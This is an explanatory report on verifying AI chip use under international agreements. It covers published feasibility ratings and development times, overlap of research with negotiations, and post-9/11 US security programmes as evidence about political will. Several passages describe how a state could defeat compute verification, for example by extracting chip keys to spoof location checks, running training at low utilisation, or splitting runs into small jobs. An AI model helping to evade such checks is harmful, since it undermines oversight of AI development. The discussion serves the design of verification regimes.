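# How feasible is verification of AI compute, and how long would it take? Ratings, development times and chip turnover

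## What verifying AI compute means, and why the time it takes matters

Verification of AI compute means checking what other parties do with their AI chips, the specialised processors used to train and run AI models. It would matter most under an international agreement to limit AI development. A government that restricts its own laboratories falls behind if a rival carries on in secret, so states may refuse to limit themselves unless they can check on one another, as Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*.

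Many of the tools for verifying AI compute exist only as designs, so researchers have published estimates of how hard each tool would be to achieve (its feasibility rating) and how many years it would take to put into use (its implementation time). *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) gives one set of these estimates. It was published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival.

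### Chips, data centres and compute

"Compute" means both the chips used for AI and the number of operations they perform. Typical AI chips include Nvidia's H100 and Google's TPU. Many are graphics processing units, or GPUs, which engineers first developed for drawing images and researchers began using to train neural networks between about 2010 and 2012. During training, a model learns from large amounts of data. Its owner then deploys it and may run many copies at once. Running a finished model is called inference. The unit for both training and inference is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, a single step of arithmetic.

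AI chips sit in data centres, which are buildings, or parts of buildings, that mainly house computers. The world has tens of thousands of data centres, but only a small fraction are likely to contain AI chips. Baker and colleagues count an activity as large-scale if it occupies thousands of AI chips for several months, and most proposals don't cover anything much smaller. An agreement can set this boundary with a compute threshold, and everything above the threshold needs checking. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) describes the threshold as the quantity of compute above which a violation becomes possible.

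Chips attract this attention because the other ingredients of AI are hard to control. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, list three technical inputs to an AI system: data, algorithms and compute. Anyone who has a dataset or a program can copy it and pass it on. A chip is a physical object that one party can withhold from another and an inspector can count. Large collections of chips also use a lot of power, and very few companies can make the chips. Scher and Thiergart estimate that fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced AI chips, and those plants depend on scarce equipment such as extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines. Sastry and colleagues concede a gap in this approach, because some specialised models, such as military ones, could be dangerous while needing little compute.

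Scher and Thiergart advise against relying on searches for data centres, even though the buildings are large and stay put. From a distance, an AI data centre is hard to tell from any other, and advances in distributed training are making it easier to link several modest sites into one training run. Electricity use is a weaker sign than it might seem, because by their figures 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, which the reactors on some aircraft carriers can generate. They say searching for buildings may work for sites with more than about 50,000 AI chips, but they would rather track the chips from the factory onwards.

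### Three questions for a verifier

A verification mechanism is any process or tool that raises one party's confidence that another is following agreed rules, usually by making violations likely to be detected. It can be as simple as a register of who owns which chips or as complex as a security circuit inside the processor. Scher and Thiergart group the mechanisms under three policy goals, each of which can be stated as a question.

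Most other parts of verification depend on knowing where the chips are. Inspectors can visit declared data centres, count the chips and install cameras. Alternatively, the chips can report their own position, for example by answering signals from servers in known places. The delay in a chip's answer sets a maximum distance between it and the server.

Once the verifier knows where the chips are, it must find out what they are being used for. Most chips that run AI models can also train them, so an operator's assurance that a data centre only does inference proves little. In one approach, the operator declares every job, the verifier tests a sample of the declarations, and both then work out whether enough unexplained chip-hours remain for a forbidden training run. Baker and colleagues instead divide the task into confirming that declared uses are accurately described and confirming that there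 are no undeclared uses. The second part covers hidden data centres as well as chips in known ones that appear idle, so verifying how chips are used partly depends on knowing where they all are.

The remaining question is whether the model a developer submits for testing is the one in use. If an agreement requires safety tests before release, a developer could submit a weaker model. Secure hardware can help by showing that the two have the same code and weights (the learned numbers that make up a model), but this doesn't show that the model is safe. MIRI's *Summary*, a plain-language account of the 2024 report, adds that as of 2026 AI capabilities are still outpacing evaluators' ability to test them.

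Whistleblower programmes and interviews with staff can help answer all three questions and need no new technology. Baker and colleagues consider their effectiveness unclear because it depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are.

### The assumed adversary

Whether a verification mechanism works depends on who is trying to defeat it. Security researchers call their assumptions about an attacker's money, skill and access a threat model. Scher and Thiergart choose a severe threat model, in which the attacker is a state of the most capable class, is willing to spend billions of dollars on evasion, and has the chips in its own buildings.

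The last condition changes the most. Suppose a chip proves its location by signing its answers with a private key, a secret number stored inside it. A smuggler who wants to resell a few crates of these chips is unlikely to be able to extract the keys, and a buyer who connects the chips to the internet risks revealing their location. The check may therefore work very well against smuggling. A state, however, can give the same chips to a well-equipped laboratory for as long as it takes to extract a key. Another machine at the declared address can then use that key to answer in place of the missing chip. MIRI judges that the security of current chips was never designed to stop an attacker with such resources. A state may also arrange for a hidden flaw to be added when the chip is designed or manufactured.

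A verifier might try to recognise training by how hard the chips are working. In an example from Scher and Thiergart, training uses on average 40% of a chip's capacity and inference 20%. An operator could disguise training by running it at 20%, but it would then take twice as long or need twice as many chips. A company racing its competitors might not accept that, but a government might well. Scher and Thiergart want mechanisms to increase the time or resources needed to cheat by several orders of magnitude, for instance by making a forbidden training run take more than 100 times as long, which is far more than the doubling in this example.

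A feasibility rating means little without its threat model. The same location feature could be nearly ready for enforcing export rules against smugglers but years away from supporting a treaty between rival powers. Much of the extra time goes on testing, and on persuading each side that the other has not planted a backdoor. Scher and Thiergart think some of this time can be saved because physical access can often replace technology. For example, a camera trained on a rack of insecure chips makes tampering much harder to hide. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) also starts from deliberately pessimistic assumptions, but still concludes that states could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort.

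### Where the years go

An estimate of "a few years" can include several stages. Governments have to reach an agreement, engineers have to research, design and test the verification mechanism (the R&D time), and factories have to make it in quantity. Then someone has to install it or, if it comes only inside new chips, wait until those chips supply most of the computing power in use, a process known as chip turnover.

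Published estimates rarely cover all four periods. Scher and Thiergart's estimates cover design and implementation and assume strong political will from the outset, so they exclude the time governments spend negotiating. For most mechanisms, R&D takes the longest. Chip turnover adds more than a year for anything that requires new chips. Sensors that monitor power or network traffic use largely familiar technology, but the world already had AI chips in the low millions in 2024, so making enough sensors could take anything from many months to a couple of years.

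Some of these periods can overlap. R&D, tracking existing chips and building a data centre that both sides trust can all start before or during negotiations, because none of them needs a treaty. A government can start tracking chips at home. Other steps have a fixed order. A chip has to exist before anyone can test it, its design has to be final before mass production, and inspectors have to find chips before they can attach devices to them. Installation in another country's data centres cannot start until that country consents. Manufacture and installation can partly overlap, because the first units can go into service while the factory makes the rest.

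A rough formula gives the time saved by overlapping R&D with the talks. Let A be the time to reach agreement, R the R&D time, and M the time for manufacture and installation together. If each period starts only when the previous one ends, the total time from the start of the talks is A + R + M. If R&D starts on the same day as the talks, the total is the larger of A and R, plus M. Suppose, for illustration, that agreement takes one year, R&D two, and manufacture and installation one. Starting R&D with the talks then cuts the total from four years to three, and finishing it before they start cuts the total to two.

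The formula slightly overstates how much R&D and diplomacy can overlap, because they are not fully independent. Engineers need some idea of what rules a device must check, and both sides need to examine a device's design before they will trust it. Flexible designs can enforce rules that negotiators settle later, so engineers need to know less about the rules in advance.

Scher and Thiergart estimate that one of the hardware routes, attaching a secure processor and a tamper-proof enclosure to existing chips, would take one to three years in total. Another, making new chips with stronger security, would take two to five years, including chip turnover. They estimate that inspections and registries would mostly take less than a year.

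### Why a few years matter

Delay makes verification a larger task. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that algorithms become about three times more efficient each year, so a model that needed 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would have needed only about 1,000 in 2024. If that rate held for five years from 2022, the same model would need about 40. A regime meant to control a fixed level of capability must therefore monitor smaller and smaller groups of chips, although the task is easier if the regime covers only the most capable models of the day. Chip-making may also spread. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a feasibility taxonomy from April 2026, warns that the concentration of manufacturing that makes hardware controls practicable will not last indefinitely.

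The more pressing reason is the pace of AI progress. *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, a November 2026 forecast from the AI Futures Project (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026), predicts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027. This is the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers working without AI. The forecast also gives a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028. Its main evidence is an estimate by METR, an independent evaluator, that the AI company Anthropic is now advancing about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because AI is helping with the research.

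For comparison with that forecast, these lead times mean that work begun in January 2027 would deliver retrofitted processors between 2028 and 2030. Secure new chips would be in wide use between 2029 and 2032. Of the routes above, only inspections and registries could be in place during 2027.

Forecasts like this one change quickly, which is a reason not to rely on them too heavily. Less than three months earlier, the most bullish member of the group had given even odds that the same milestone would arrive before 2029. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), two members had already brought forward their dates for the automation of coding by more than a year. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, thinks people are now overreacting. He argues that METR's finding concerns the automation of AI research, and that progress from there to superintelligence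 may have to wait for data from other fields. He also suspects that Anthropic has been giving its researchers more chips for experiments, which would mean that part of the speed-up came from the chips rather than from AI.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a Forecasting Research Institute survey from April and May, reports a much slower timeline. It asked when most of its panel would agree that artificial general intelligence exists (roughly, AI that outperforms strong professionals at nearly all desk work for an affordable price). The median expert gave an 80% chance of this before 2100 and, if it happens, a median year of 2050. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of prediction, said 2047. On that timeline, even a five-year chip programme begun in January 2027 would finish about 15 years before artificial general intelligence arrives.

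That survey's near-term forecasts soon looked too low, however. Panellists also predicted the longest software task that AI would complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, and the median answers were between three and four hours. METR had measured a model at three hours and six minutes before the survey closed. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it the most. This record doesn't refute a date of 2050, but it makes that date a poor basis for an unhurried plan.

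The 2027 forecast for AI researchers assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI development, which an agreement to limit development would do. Under such an agreement, mechanisms that take longer to develop could arrive after 2027 and still be useful, provided that those available within months had kept the agreement in place until then.

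## The 2024 ratings by Scher and Thiergart, and how their scale works

The lead times of one to three years for a retrofit and two to five for new chips are part of a much larger set of estimates. In the appendix to their report, Scher and Thiergart list more than 100 mechanisms and give each one a feasibility rating (High, Medium or Low) and a number of years. They explain both in a half-page note headed "Feasibility Estimates". They published the report in November 2024 and posted it on arXiv in June 2025.

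### What the labels and the years mean

A high rating means the researchers know of no major technological hurdle. In their words, "the world basically knows how to do this", even if some details are fiddly. Medium means a mechanism needs some innovation, which fewer than 200 experts could probably achieve in a year. Low means a mechanism is either particularly intractable politically or very difficult technically.

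The 200 experts are only the people who solve the technical problem. Deploying a mechanism could take thousands more, but Scher and Thiergart assume this is easy once the technology is mature and governments want it enough.

The development times, given in years, cover design and implementation. Scher and Thiergart assume global political will "similar to the U.S. response to 9/11", and they call their assumptions very optimistic. They describe the ratings as preliminary and quick, and have low confidence in most of them.

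Under this assumption, the years count from when governments make the work a priority. A rating of two to four years, given in November 2024, therefore doesn't mean the work will be finished between late 2026 and late 2028. Research since then may have shortened the R&D time that remains, but not necessarily by the two years that have passed.

The ratings draw on published work and conversations with experts. Scher and Thiergart thank 36 people for discussion or feedback, including some who had proposed mechanisms on the list. But Scher did most of the analysis, and the report doesn't describe a survey or formal method for turning those conversations into numbers. Most mechanisms have no more than a few sentences of notes, and only four get a longer discussion of their feasibility.

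The inference classifier, one of those four, illustrates how Scher and Thiergart reach a rating. It is a small program that reads the requests sent to an AI model and the model's answers, and flags forbidden content. One country would write it and another would have to run it. Scher and Thiergart rate it Medium, at one to two years. AI companies already use similar filters, hundreds to thousands of experts could work on it, and hiding the program's workings from the country that runs it looks like a standard software problem. The remaining difficulties are defining what is forbidden and making sure that everything passes through the filter. Proving that the filter is actually running is a separate mechanism, which they rate Medium at one to four years because the chips would probably need better security. The reasons given for the classifier's rating support Medium well enough, but they don't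 explain why the work should take two years and not three.

### A selection of the ratings

The table lists 13 of the ratings and describes the mechanisms in plain words. "Flexible hardware-enabled guarantee" (FlexHEG) is the general name for a secure processor and enclosure that engineers could attach to existing chips or build into new ones.

| Mechanism | How it works | Feasibility | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
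| Chip registry | Owners tell a regulator which chips they have and where | High | Under 1 |
| Cameras in data centres | Inspectors watch for anyone removing, adding or altering chips | High | Under 1 |
| Bandwidth limits through network equipment | Slow links between small groups of chips make large training runs impractical | High | 1–2 |
| Tamper-evident chips | Interference leaves detectable traces | High | 1–5 |
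| Ping-based location | Servers time a chip's replies to estimate its distance | High | 2–4 |
| Compute accounting | An operator shows that too little unexplained chip time remains for a violation | Medium | Under 1 |
| Code inspection | Inspectors read the code that a developer is running | Medium | 1–2 |
| Tamper-proof chips | Interference disables the chip | Medium | 1–5 |
| Partial re-running | A verifier repeats segments of a declared job and compares the results | Medium | 1–5 |
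| Jointly trusted data centre | Both sides can run checks there without secrets leaking | Medium | 1–6 |
| FlexHEG | A secure processor enforces rules that an international body can update | Medium | 2–5 |
| Numerical precision | A verifier tries to recognise training from how precisely the chips calculate | Low | Under 1 |
| Blocking training operations | Software prevents chips from doing the calculations that training needs | Low | 2–15 |

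The full appendix has 108 rated entries, counting a few mechanisms that appear twice. Of these, 47 are rated High, 57 Medium and 4 Low. About two-thirds of the High entries (32) have a development time of under a year.

The feasibility label describes how much invention is left, and the years describe how long everything takes, so a mechanism rated High won't necessarily be ready sooner than one rated Medium. Ping-based location is rated High because engineers know how to time a chip's replies, but it could still take two to four years because the chips may need better protection for their private keys. Compute accounting, by contrast, has unsolved problems but needs no new hardware of its own. Tamper-evident and tamper-proof chips have the same range of years but different labels. The years are therefore more useful than the label for planning what could be in place by a given date.

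### What the labels mix together

The definition of Low combines two obstacles. Nobody may know how to build the mechanism, which calls for engineering, or governments may refuse to accept it, which calls for diplomacy.

None of the four Low ratings seems to have been given for political reasons. One of them, blocking training operations, fits the technical half of the definition. It would mean preventing chips from doing backpropagation, the calculation used to work out how to adjust a model's weights during training. Backpropagation is mathematically similar to other calculations that chips do, so Scher and Thiergart think a block would probably require replacing the whole AI software stack with approved libraries and stopping developers from writing code outside them. They add that it may be impossible.

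The other three Low ratings fit neither half. All three are ways of recognising training from the outside, and all have a time of under a year:

- **Numerical precision.** People sometimes suppose that training needs more precise arithmetic than inference, but developers have trained large models at low precision.
- **The number of chips on one job.** Large training runs occupy thousands of chips for many days, but a state can split a run into smaller, innocent-looking jobs.
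- **Sudden changes across many chips.** The start of a training run can cause a visible jump in power use, but an operator can hide it by adding servers slowly.

A verifier could measure any of these quickly, but the measurements wouldn't reveal much about a state that was trying to hide something. Low therefore means "ineffective" here, which is not in the definition.

Scher and Thiergart don't apply that standard everywhere. They give self-reported evaluations, in which developers report their own test results, a rating of High and under a year, while noting that these provide very little confidence. They give satellite photography the same rating, although it is unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from others. A High rating is therefore no evidence that a mechanism would detect violations.

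A later catalogue, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026), groups 28 ways of checking limits on research and sorts each group by priority. Scher describes priority as an informal assessment of costs, such as lost privacy, R&D and difficulty, against benefits, which explicitly include effectiveness against the likely violators. He leaves out the least promising options. Sorting by priority avoids the problem with numerical precision, but a government can't work out from a ranking how many years to allow.

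Some politically difficult methods carry the other two labels, High and Medium. In their 2024 ratings, Scher and Thiergart rate inspections of military production sites High, with an estimate of two to four years, even though they note that political will and privacy are a large barrier. They say code inspection is not particularly difficult technically, but rate it only Medium because inspectors would see some of a country's most closely guarded secrets.

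The assumption of strong political will may explain part of this. If governments already strongly want verification, few mechanisms should count as politically intractable. But the researchers don't treat political will as entirely constant. They suggest that low-tech versions of the jointly trusted data centre could be viable sooner but would require more political will, which implies that governments might not have enough.

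The Medium rating has a different weakness, which is that it covers a wide range of development times. Seven Medium entries have a time of under a year, but two others have much longer ones. These are "provably safe AI", a family of research programmes that aim to prove mathematically that an AI system will stay within set limits (3–15 years), and training models so that they won't help anyone break treaties ("1–100?" years). Neither fits well with a definition of fewer than 200 experts working for a year. Manufacturing delays can explain why a Medium hardware project takes five years, but these two are mainly research problems. The range for treaty-abiding models seems to cover two tasks. Scher and Thiergart think a few years of serious effort could make the models of 2024 reliable enough, but they can't put an upper limit on the time needed for much more advanced ones.

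The threshold of 200 experts also applies to each mechanism separately, so a verification system that needed ten Medium mechanisms at once might need up to 2,000 experts for a year. Scher and Thiergart estimate that hundreds to thousands of people could contribute to frontier AI development, chip design or chip manufacture. If so, the ten projects would compete for the same staff. Scher later suggests thousands or tens of thousands for frontier AI research alone, which would make a shortage less likely, though still possible.

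### What the ranges leave out

None of the ranges has a stated probability. For example, the estimate for ping-based location is two to four years. Assuming the true figure is as likely to fall above that range as below it, the chance that the work takes more than four years is 25% if the range was meant to have a 50% chance of being right, but only 5% if it was meant to have a 90% chance. That difference would matter to a government deciding whether to sign a treaty that depends on the mechanism.

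"Under 1 year" is vague in another way, since it could mean a week or eleven months. MIRI says in its summary that inspectors could start visiting data centres and counting chips "almost immediately", which suggests that some of these entries would take much less time than others.

Some of the ranges are wide less because of uncertainty than because one entry covers several designs. Tamper-evident chips have a range of one to five years, but the entry covers video surveillance and seals as well as features inside the chip. Some of these work on existing chips and others require replacing them. A government that had already chosen cameras and seals would have little reason to plan for five years. The range of one to six years for a jointly trusted data centre seems to have the same cause. A site that relies on strict limits on outgoing data and on staff who live there with little outside contact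 is at the quick end, while one that needs new, more secure chips is at the slow end. Splitting each of these entries into two with narrower ranges would be more useful.

The ranges also assume that development succeeds. Scher and Thiergart give 2–15 years for blocking training operations, which they think may be impossible, so 15 years can only be their upper estimate for a project that succeeds. The same applies to some of the Medium ratings. For example, they give one to five years for proving that a test has brought out everything a model can do, but add that this may be impossible for sufficiently advanced AI.

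Scher and Thiergart also don't always specify how robust a mechanism would be at the end of the development time they give. They conclude that governments could have minimal versions of many mechanisms in months and more robust ones in a few years, but individual entries don't always make clear which version they describe. For example, they rate operating licences on current chips Medium, at one to three years. These licences would change a chip's built-in software so that it stopped working unless a regulator renewed its permission. Scher and Thiergart think the licences are very unlikely to hold out against a state, which is the adversary in their threat model, unless something like a camera also monitors the chips. So either the estimate includes this extra monitoring, or it is for a mechanism that falls short of their own standard.

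Small differences between the figures are not very informative. The development time for limits on bandwidth between groups of chips is under a year in one entry, one to two years in another, and under two years in the longer discussion. The entries describe slightly different things, but all three figures are compatible with "within two years", which is probably as precise as quick estimates like these can be.

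### From single mechanisms to a working system

A treaty would rely on several mechanisms at once, and the time needed for the whole system depends on how they fit together. Compute accounting is a good example because the time rated for it alone is so short.

Scher and Thiergart estimate that the accounting method would take under a year to develop, but an operator's accounts are of little use until someone can check them. One way to check them is partial re-running, in which the operator hands over a detailed record of a job and the verifier repeats small segments to see whether the results match. Its estimated development time is one to five years. If the accounting method were ready after ten months and re-running after four years, the full system would be ready after four years.

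When work on all the necessary parts starts at the same time, the time for the system, T, is that of the slowest part:

T = max(T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ)

Accounting (under 1 year) and re-running (1–5 years) together therefore take 1–5 years to develop. The records contain model weights and code, so the verifier has to re-run the work in a data centre that both sides trust not to leak them. Such a data centre would take 1–6 years to develop, so the system with all three parts also takes 1–6 years.

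Re-running depends on a data centre, so its maximum development time shouldn't be shorter than the data centre's. Scher and Thiergart mention that there may be other ways to check a record, which could explain the difference, or it may reflect how rough the numbers are.

The formula assumes that the parts can be developed in parallel. Engineers could develop much of the re-running method on ordinary computers, but some final testing would have to wait until the data centre was finished. If all the work on re-running had to wait, the times would add up to 2–11 years, but that is too pessimistic.

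The appendix is also inconsistent about whether an estimate includes the time needed to develop prerequisites. The estimate for location tracking through a FlexHEG includes the FlexHEG itself. Both have a range of two to five years, and according to the notes, tracking would take less than a year once the FlexHEG existed. Checking that nobody has tampered with the chips has an estimate of under a year, with a note that this is easy given good tamper-evident chips, but that estimate excludes the time to develop those chips, which could be up to five years.

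The labels can also mislead when a method depends on a technology with a lower rating. Scher and Thiergart rate ping-based location as High, but it requires chips that can keep a private key safe. They rate secure cryptography on the chip as Medium, partly because nobody is sure how well current chips would resist an attack.

Needing several parts also makes a late finish more likely. Suppose a system has three necessary parts, and each has an even chance of being ready within three years. If their delays are unrelated, the chance that all three are ready by then is ½ × ½ × ½, or one in eight. But delays often have a common cause, such as a shortage of security engineers, and then the parts tend to be ready or late together. If they were always ready or late together, the chance would rise to one in two. The chance for the whole system can't be higher than the chance for its least likely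 part.

Alternatives have the opposite effect. If any one of three methods would be enough, and each has the same even chance of being ready within three years, the probability that at least one is ready by then is 1 − ⅛, or seven in eight. The system then takes as long as its fastest route, and each route takes as long as its slowest part.

Compute accounting does have alternatives to re-running. The operator could arrange its chips in small groups with slow links between them, or it could let inspectors read its code. Putting the ratings together gives these times:

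| Way of checking the accounts | Necessary parts and their ratings in years | Time for the route |
|---|---|---|
| Re-running | Accounting (under 1), re-running (1–5), trusted data centre (1–6) | 1–6 years |
| Bandwidth limits | Accounting (under 1), network equipment (1–2), cameras (under 1) | 1–2 years |
| Code inspection | Accounting (under 1), inspectors reading code (1–2) | 1–2 years |

If any one of the three routes is enough, the estimated development time falls from 1–6 years to 1–2 years. Giving inspectors more access can therefore make up for technology that is not ready. For example, an inspector who is allowed to read the code does not have to wait for a data centre that both sides trust. Scher and Thiergart expect this approach to work "given sufficient political will".

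The shorter estimate holds only if the quick methods can cover enough of the chips. Chips connected by slow links can still answer questions in text, but the links may rule out permitted work that moves more data, such as generating video. Suppose a data centre spends 70% of its chip time on text and 30% on video, and a forbidden training run would need 20%. Bandwidth limits account for the 70%, but the remaining 30% is more than enough for the forbidden run, so the operator has to account for at least another 10%. It could let inspectors read the code on those chips. It could also switch some of them off and lose the work they do, an option Scher and Thiergart rate as High, with a development time of under a year. If the operator will do neither, re-running becomes necessary and the estimate returns to 1–6 years.

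## Political will as an assumption: what the response to the September 11 attacks delivered, and when

The development times in the 2024 ratings hold only if governments everywhere are as committed as the United States was after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Scher and Thiergart define political will as "committed support from key decision-makers", but they don't say which parts of the American response they mean. That response is a useful test because Congress wrote deadlines into several of the laws that followed, and its auditors, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), checked whether agencies met them. Most of the evidence below comes from the GAO.

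### Airport screening

Congress acted quickly at first. On 19 November 2001, ten weeks after the attacks, the President signed a law that created the Transportation Security Administration (TSA). The law gave the agency one year to put federal screeners in more than 440 commercial airports, and until 31 December 2002 to screen all checked baggage with explosive detection equipment.

The TSA met its hiring deadline of 19 November 2002, which had looked unachievable for most of the preceding year. GAO (2002) reported that by 13 July, with about two-thirds of the time gone, the agency had hired only 2,475 (7.5%) of the 33,000 passenger screeners it needed. Berrick (2004), in *Aviation Security*, a GAO testimony to Congress, reported that more than 55,000 passenger and baggage screeners were in place by the deadline.

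The rush caused problems. Some airports had too many screeners and others too few, and the TSA soon set out to cut 6,000 screeners. Undercover tests found that screeners were weak at spotting dangerous objects, and the TSA began such tests on checked baggage only in January 2003, after the original baggage deadline had passed. The law had set a date for having screeners at work, which is easier to meet than a standard for what they detect. An AI inspectorate could likewise have inspectors on site before anyone knows how well they catch cheating.

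Baggage screening took longer. The TSA planned to install about 1,100 large scanners and 6,000 smaller devices that detect traces of explosives, but by June 2002 only 200 of each were in use. Congress gave airports that couldn't comply another year. By early 2004 the TSA had deployed about as many machines as it had planned, but several large airports had also missed the extended deadline. Berrick reports that about two-thirds of the TSA airport directors who were falling short cited absent, untrained or too few staff, and almost half cited missing or broken machines. Half of these directors had been falling short for more than 200 days in a row.

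The machines already existed, but fitting them into working airports was difficult. Many large airports put minivan-sized scanners in their lobbies, where staff had to carry each bag to the machine and back. The TSA estimated that building the scanners into the conveyor systems would cost as much as $3–5 billion. In the meantime, the law allowed screeners to use dogs, search bags by hand or check that each bag's owner was on the flight. These methods allowed the TSA to announce that all checked baggage would be screened, even at airports with an extension. This is a modest precedent for Scher and Thiergart's view that people with physical access can substitute for technology that isn't ready.

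### Cargo and identity cards

Congress set two more deadlines in 2007, in a law based on the recommendations of the 9/11 Commission, the official inquiry into the attacks. The first required screening of all cargo on passenger aircraft by August 2010. According to *Aviation Security* (Lord, 2011), another GAO testimony, the TSA expected long delays if airlines did all the screening, so it let shippers, warehouses and other firms apply to screen cargo earlier in its journey. In August 2010 the agency reported full screening of domestic cargo, on time.

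The figures behind that result came from the industry, and the TSA had no way to verify them. It had not approved any equipment for screening the large pallets and containers that wide-body aircraft carry, and it was still testing some of the equipment that airlines were already using. A regulator could similarly declare an AI agreement "verified" by adding up what the companies had told it.

The TSA missed the 2010 deadline for cargo arriving from abroad, where it had limited authority over the companies involved. It moved its target to the end of 2011, then to 3 December 2012. The trade publication Air Cargo Next reported that a key reason for the second delay was the difficulty of verifying what international airlines said they had screened. GAO found in a 2012 audit that the requirement was still unmet.

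The other 2007 deadline was far more ambitious. From 1 July 2012, the U.S. Code's *Screening and scanning of cargo containers* required foreign ports to scan every sea container bound for the United States before loading it. In the 2008 fiscal year, 611 ports sent 9.8 million such containers. GAO's *Supply Chain Security* found that none of the ports that first tried full scanning had reached 100%. Ports with little traffic scanned most of their containers, but the larger ones never kept the rate above 5%.

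FreightWaves quoted Janet Napolitano, then head of the Department of Homeland Security, as saying the deadline would require more staff, the redesign of many ports and "technologies that do not currently exist". The law lets the department postpone the deadline by two years at a time. After three extensions, which moved it to July 2018, GAO noted that the department still had no viable solution. No one had established whether the task was possible. An earlier law had required a feasibility analysis, and GAO recommended one again, but the customs agency declined. By then it had cut the trial from six ports to one and had no funds for the analysis.

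The slowest programme, REAL ID, needed no new technology or foreign help. The REAL ID Act of 2005 set minimum security standards for state-issued driver's licences. Federal agencies were to stop accepting licences that fell short, for example at airport checkpoints, from 11 May 2008. States faced an estimated cost of $14.6 billion with little federal funding, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Real ID deadline delayed* (2007), and the Department of Homeland Security offered them a postponement more than a year before the deadline. By 2009, at least 25 states had legislated against the act over cost, privacy and states' rights, according to Fox News' *Real ID deadline nears, lawmakers warn of privacy concerns*.

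Enforcement of the REAL ID rules began on 7 May 2025, almost 17 years late, and federal agencies have until 5 May 2027 to apply them in full. In January 2024 only 56% of licences and identity cards in circulation met the standard. TSA's *Minimum Standards for Driver's Licenses and Identification Cards Acceptable by Federal Agencies* (2025) attributes this partly to the repeated extensions, which led the public to expect another and feel no urgency. By January 2026, about 6% of air travellers lacked acceptable identification, according to Reuters' *TSA says 6% of US air travelers not in compliance* (2026), and the TSA was about to start charging them $45.

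### What commitment sped up

The table measures each programme from the passage of its law and adds two features that might explain the result.

| Programme | Time allowed | Result | Technology ready at the start? | Who had to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airport screeners | 1 year | On time | Yes | One federal agency |
| Checked baggage | 13 months | Incomplete at several large airports after 25 months | Yes | One agency, with the airports |
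| Domestic air cargo | About 3 years | Reported on time, from unverified figures | Partly | Airlines, shippers and warehouses |
| Inbound air cargo | About 3 years | Unmet after almost 5 years | Partly | Foreign companies and governments |
| Sea containers | About 5 years | Unmet; third extension ran to year 11 | No | Hundreds of foreign ports |
| REAL ID | 3 years | Enforcement began after 20 years | Yes | Every state and licence holder |

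Agencies reported meeting two of the six deadlines, but the evidence is solid only for the screener deadline. Strong political commitment produced a new agency, a workforce and thousands of machines very quickly. Some parts of verification, such as a register of chips or a team of inspectors, also depend on hiring, buying and legislating at home. Scher and Thiergart's estimates of under a year look reasonable for these parts.

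Urgency did less to speed up construction. More recently, GAO found that unexpected construction problems had helped push the cost of installing large vehicle scanners at American border crossings above estimates. Congress had asked for a plan to scan everything at land crossings by 2027, but by February 2025, 52 of the 153 planned scanners were fully operational.

The record gives even less reason to expect fast research. By February 2004, little more than two years after the attacks, competing priorities and a tight budget were delaying the TSA's work on better detection equipment. Lord also warns that government programmes relying on immature technology have tended to exceed their budgets and schedules. This matters because R&D takes up most of the time in the 2024 ratings. The evidence is weak, though, because none of the six programmes was a crash research effort by a couple of hundred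 specialists, roughly what a Medium rating describes. The comparison with September 11 neither supports nor refutes the idea that such an effort would finish in a year.

Missed deadlines don't prove that expert forecasts would have been equally wrong, because a deadline set by Congress is a political target, and nobody appears to have asked engineers whether the container deadline was achievable. The slowest programmes also began later and depended on more parties than the fast ones, and six cases are too few to separate the effect of fading attention from the effect of needing so many parties to cooperate. REAL ID does show, however, that a programme can stall for many years without any technical or foreign obstacle.

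### Breaking political will into parts

"Strong political will" is too vague to monitor, but it has at least five parts that an outsider can look for. Each part was missing from at least one of these programmes.

Funding is the easiest sign of political will to observe. For a mechanism rated at two to five years, that means a budget that lasts beyond the announcement, until the research is done. The REAL ID Act, by contrast, left most of its costs to the states, and many of them resisted.

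An agency has legal authority when a law lets it compel the people whose cooperation it needs. The TSA had this power over passenger screening at American airports but much less over cargo companies abroad. The federal government couldn't order states to issue better driver's licences. It could only threaten to reject the old ones, and it kept postponing the date when it would do so.

Inspectors also need permission to enter particular sites and see particular things. A government can pass a strong law and still exempt its military data centres. A list of sites and a first visit would be evidence of access.

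Rivals consent by signing an agreement that commits each side to being checked. Money cannot replace that consent, because a country that pays for ten thousand inspectors may still be unable to place one in another country's data centre.

The persistence of political will is its hardest aspect to judge in advance, and it matters most for slow mechanisms. If, for illustration, strong commitment had a 20% chance of lapsing each year, its chance of surviving n years would be 0.8ⁿ, or 80% for one year, 64% for two and 33% for five. The commitment would then probably lapse before a five-year programme to build and distribute new chips was finished. Early signs of weakening commitment include extended deadlines and research budgets that shrink once news coverage has shifted to other subjects.

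### Why rivals are a harder case

Scher and Thiergart assume *global* political will as strong as the will that followed September 11, but the attacks didn't produce that will worldwide. The attacks struck one country, and its government could respond largely by giving orders at home. Progress slowed when that government needed help from abroad, even though it was dealing with trading partners who wanted access to the American market. An AI agreement would require a strategic rival to open some of its most sensitive buildings.

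A shock might not push both sides in the same direction. If an AI accident in the United States persuaded Washington to stop, Beijing might conclude that American laboratories were careless and that it had a chance to overtake them. The 2024 assumption would hold only if both governments simultaneously feared the technology more than they feared falling behind each other.

A treaty might do better than the container law in one respect, because each side in an arms-control agreement accepts checks in exchange for being able to check the other. The container law put much of the burden on foreign ports for the sake of American security. Some governments responded that they might demand scans of American exports in return, and GAO counted this among the obstacles.

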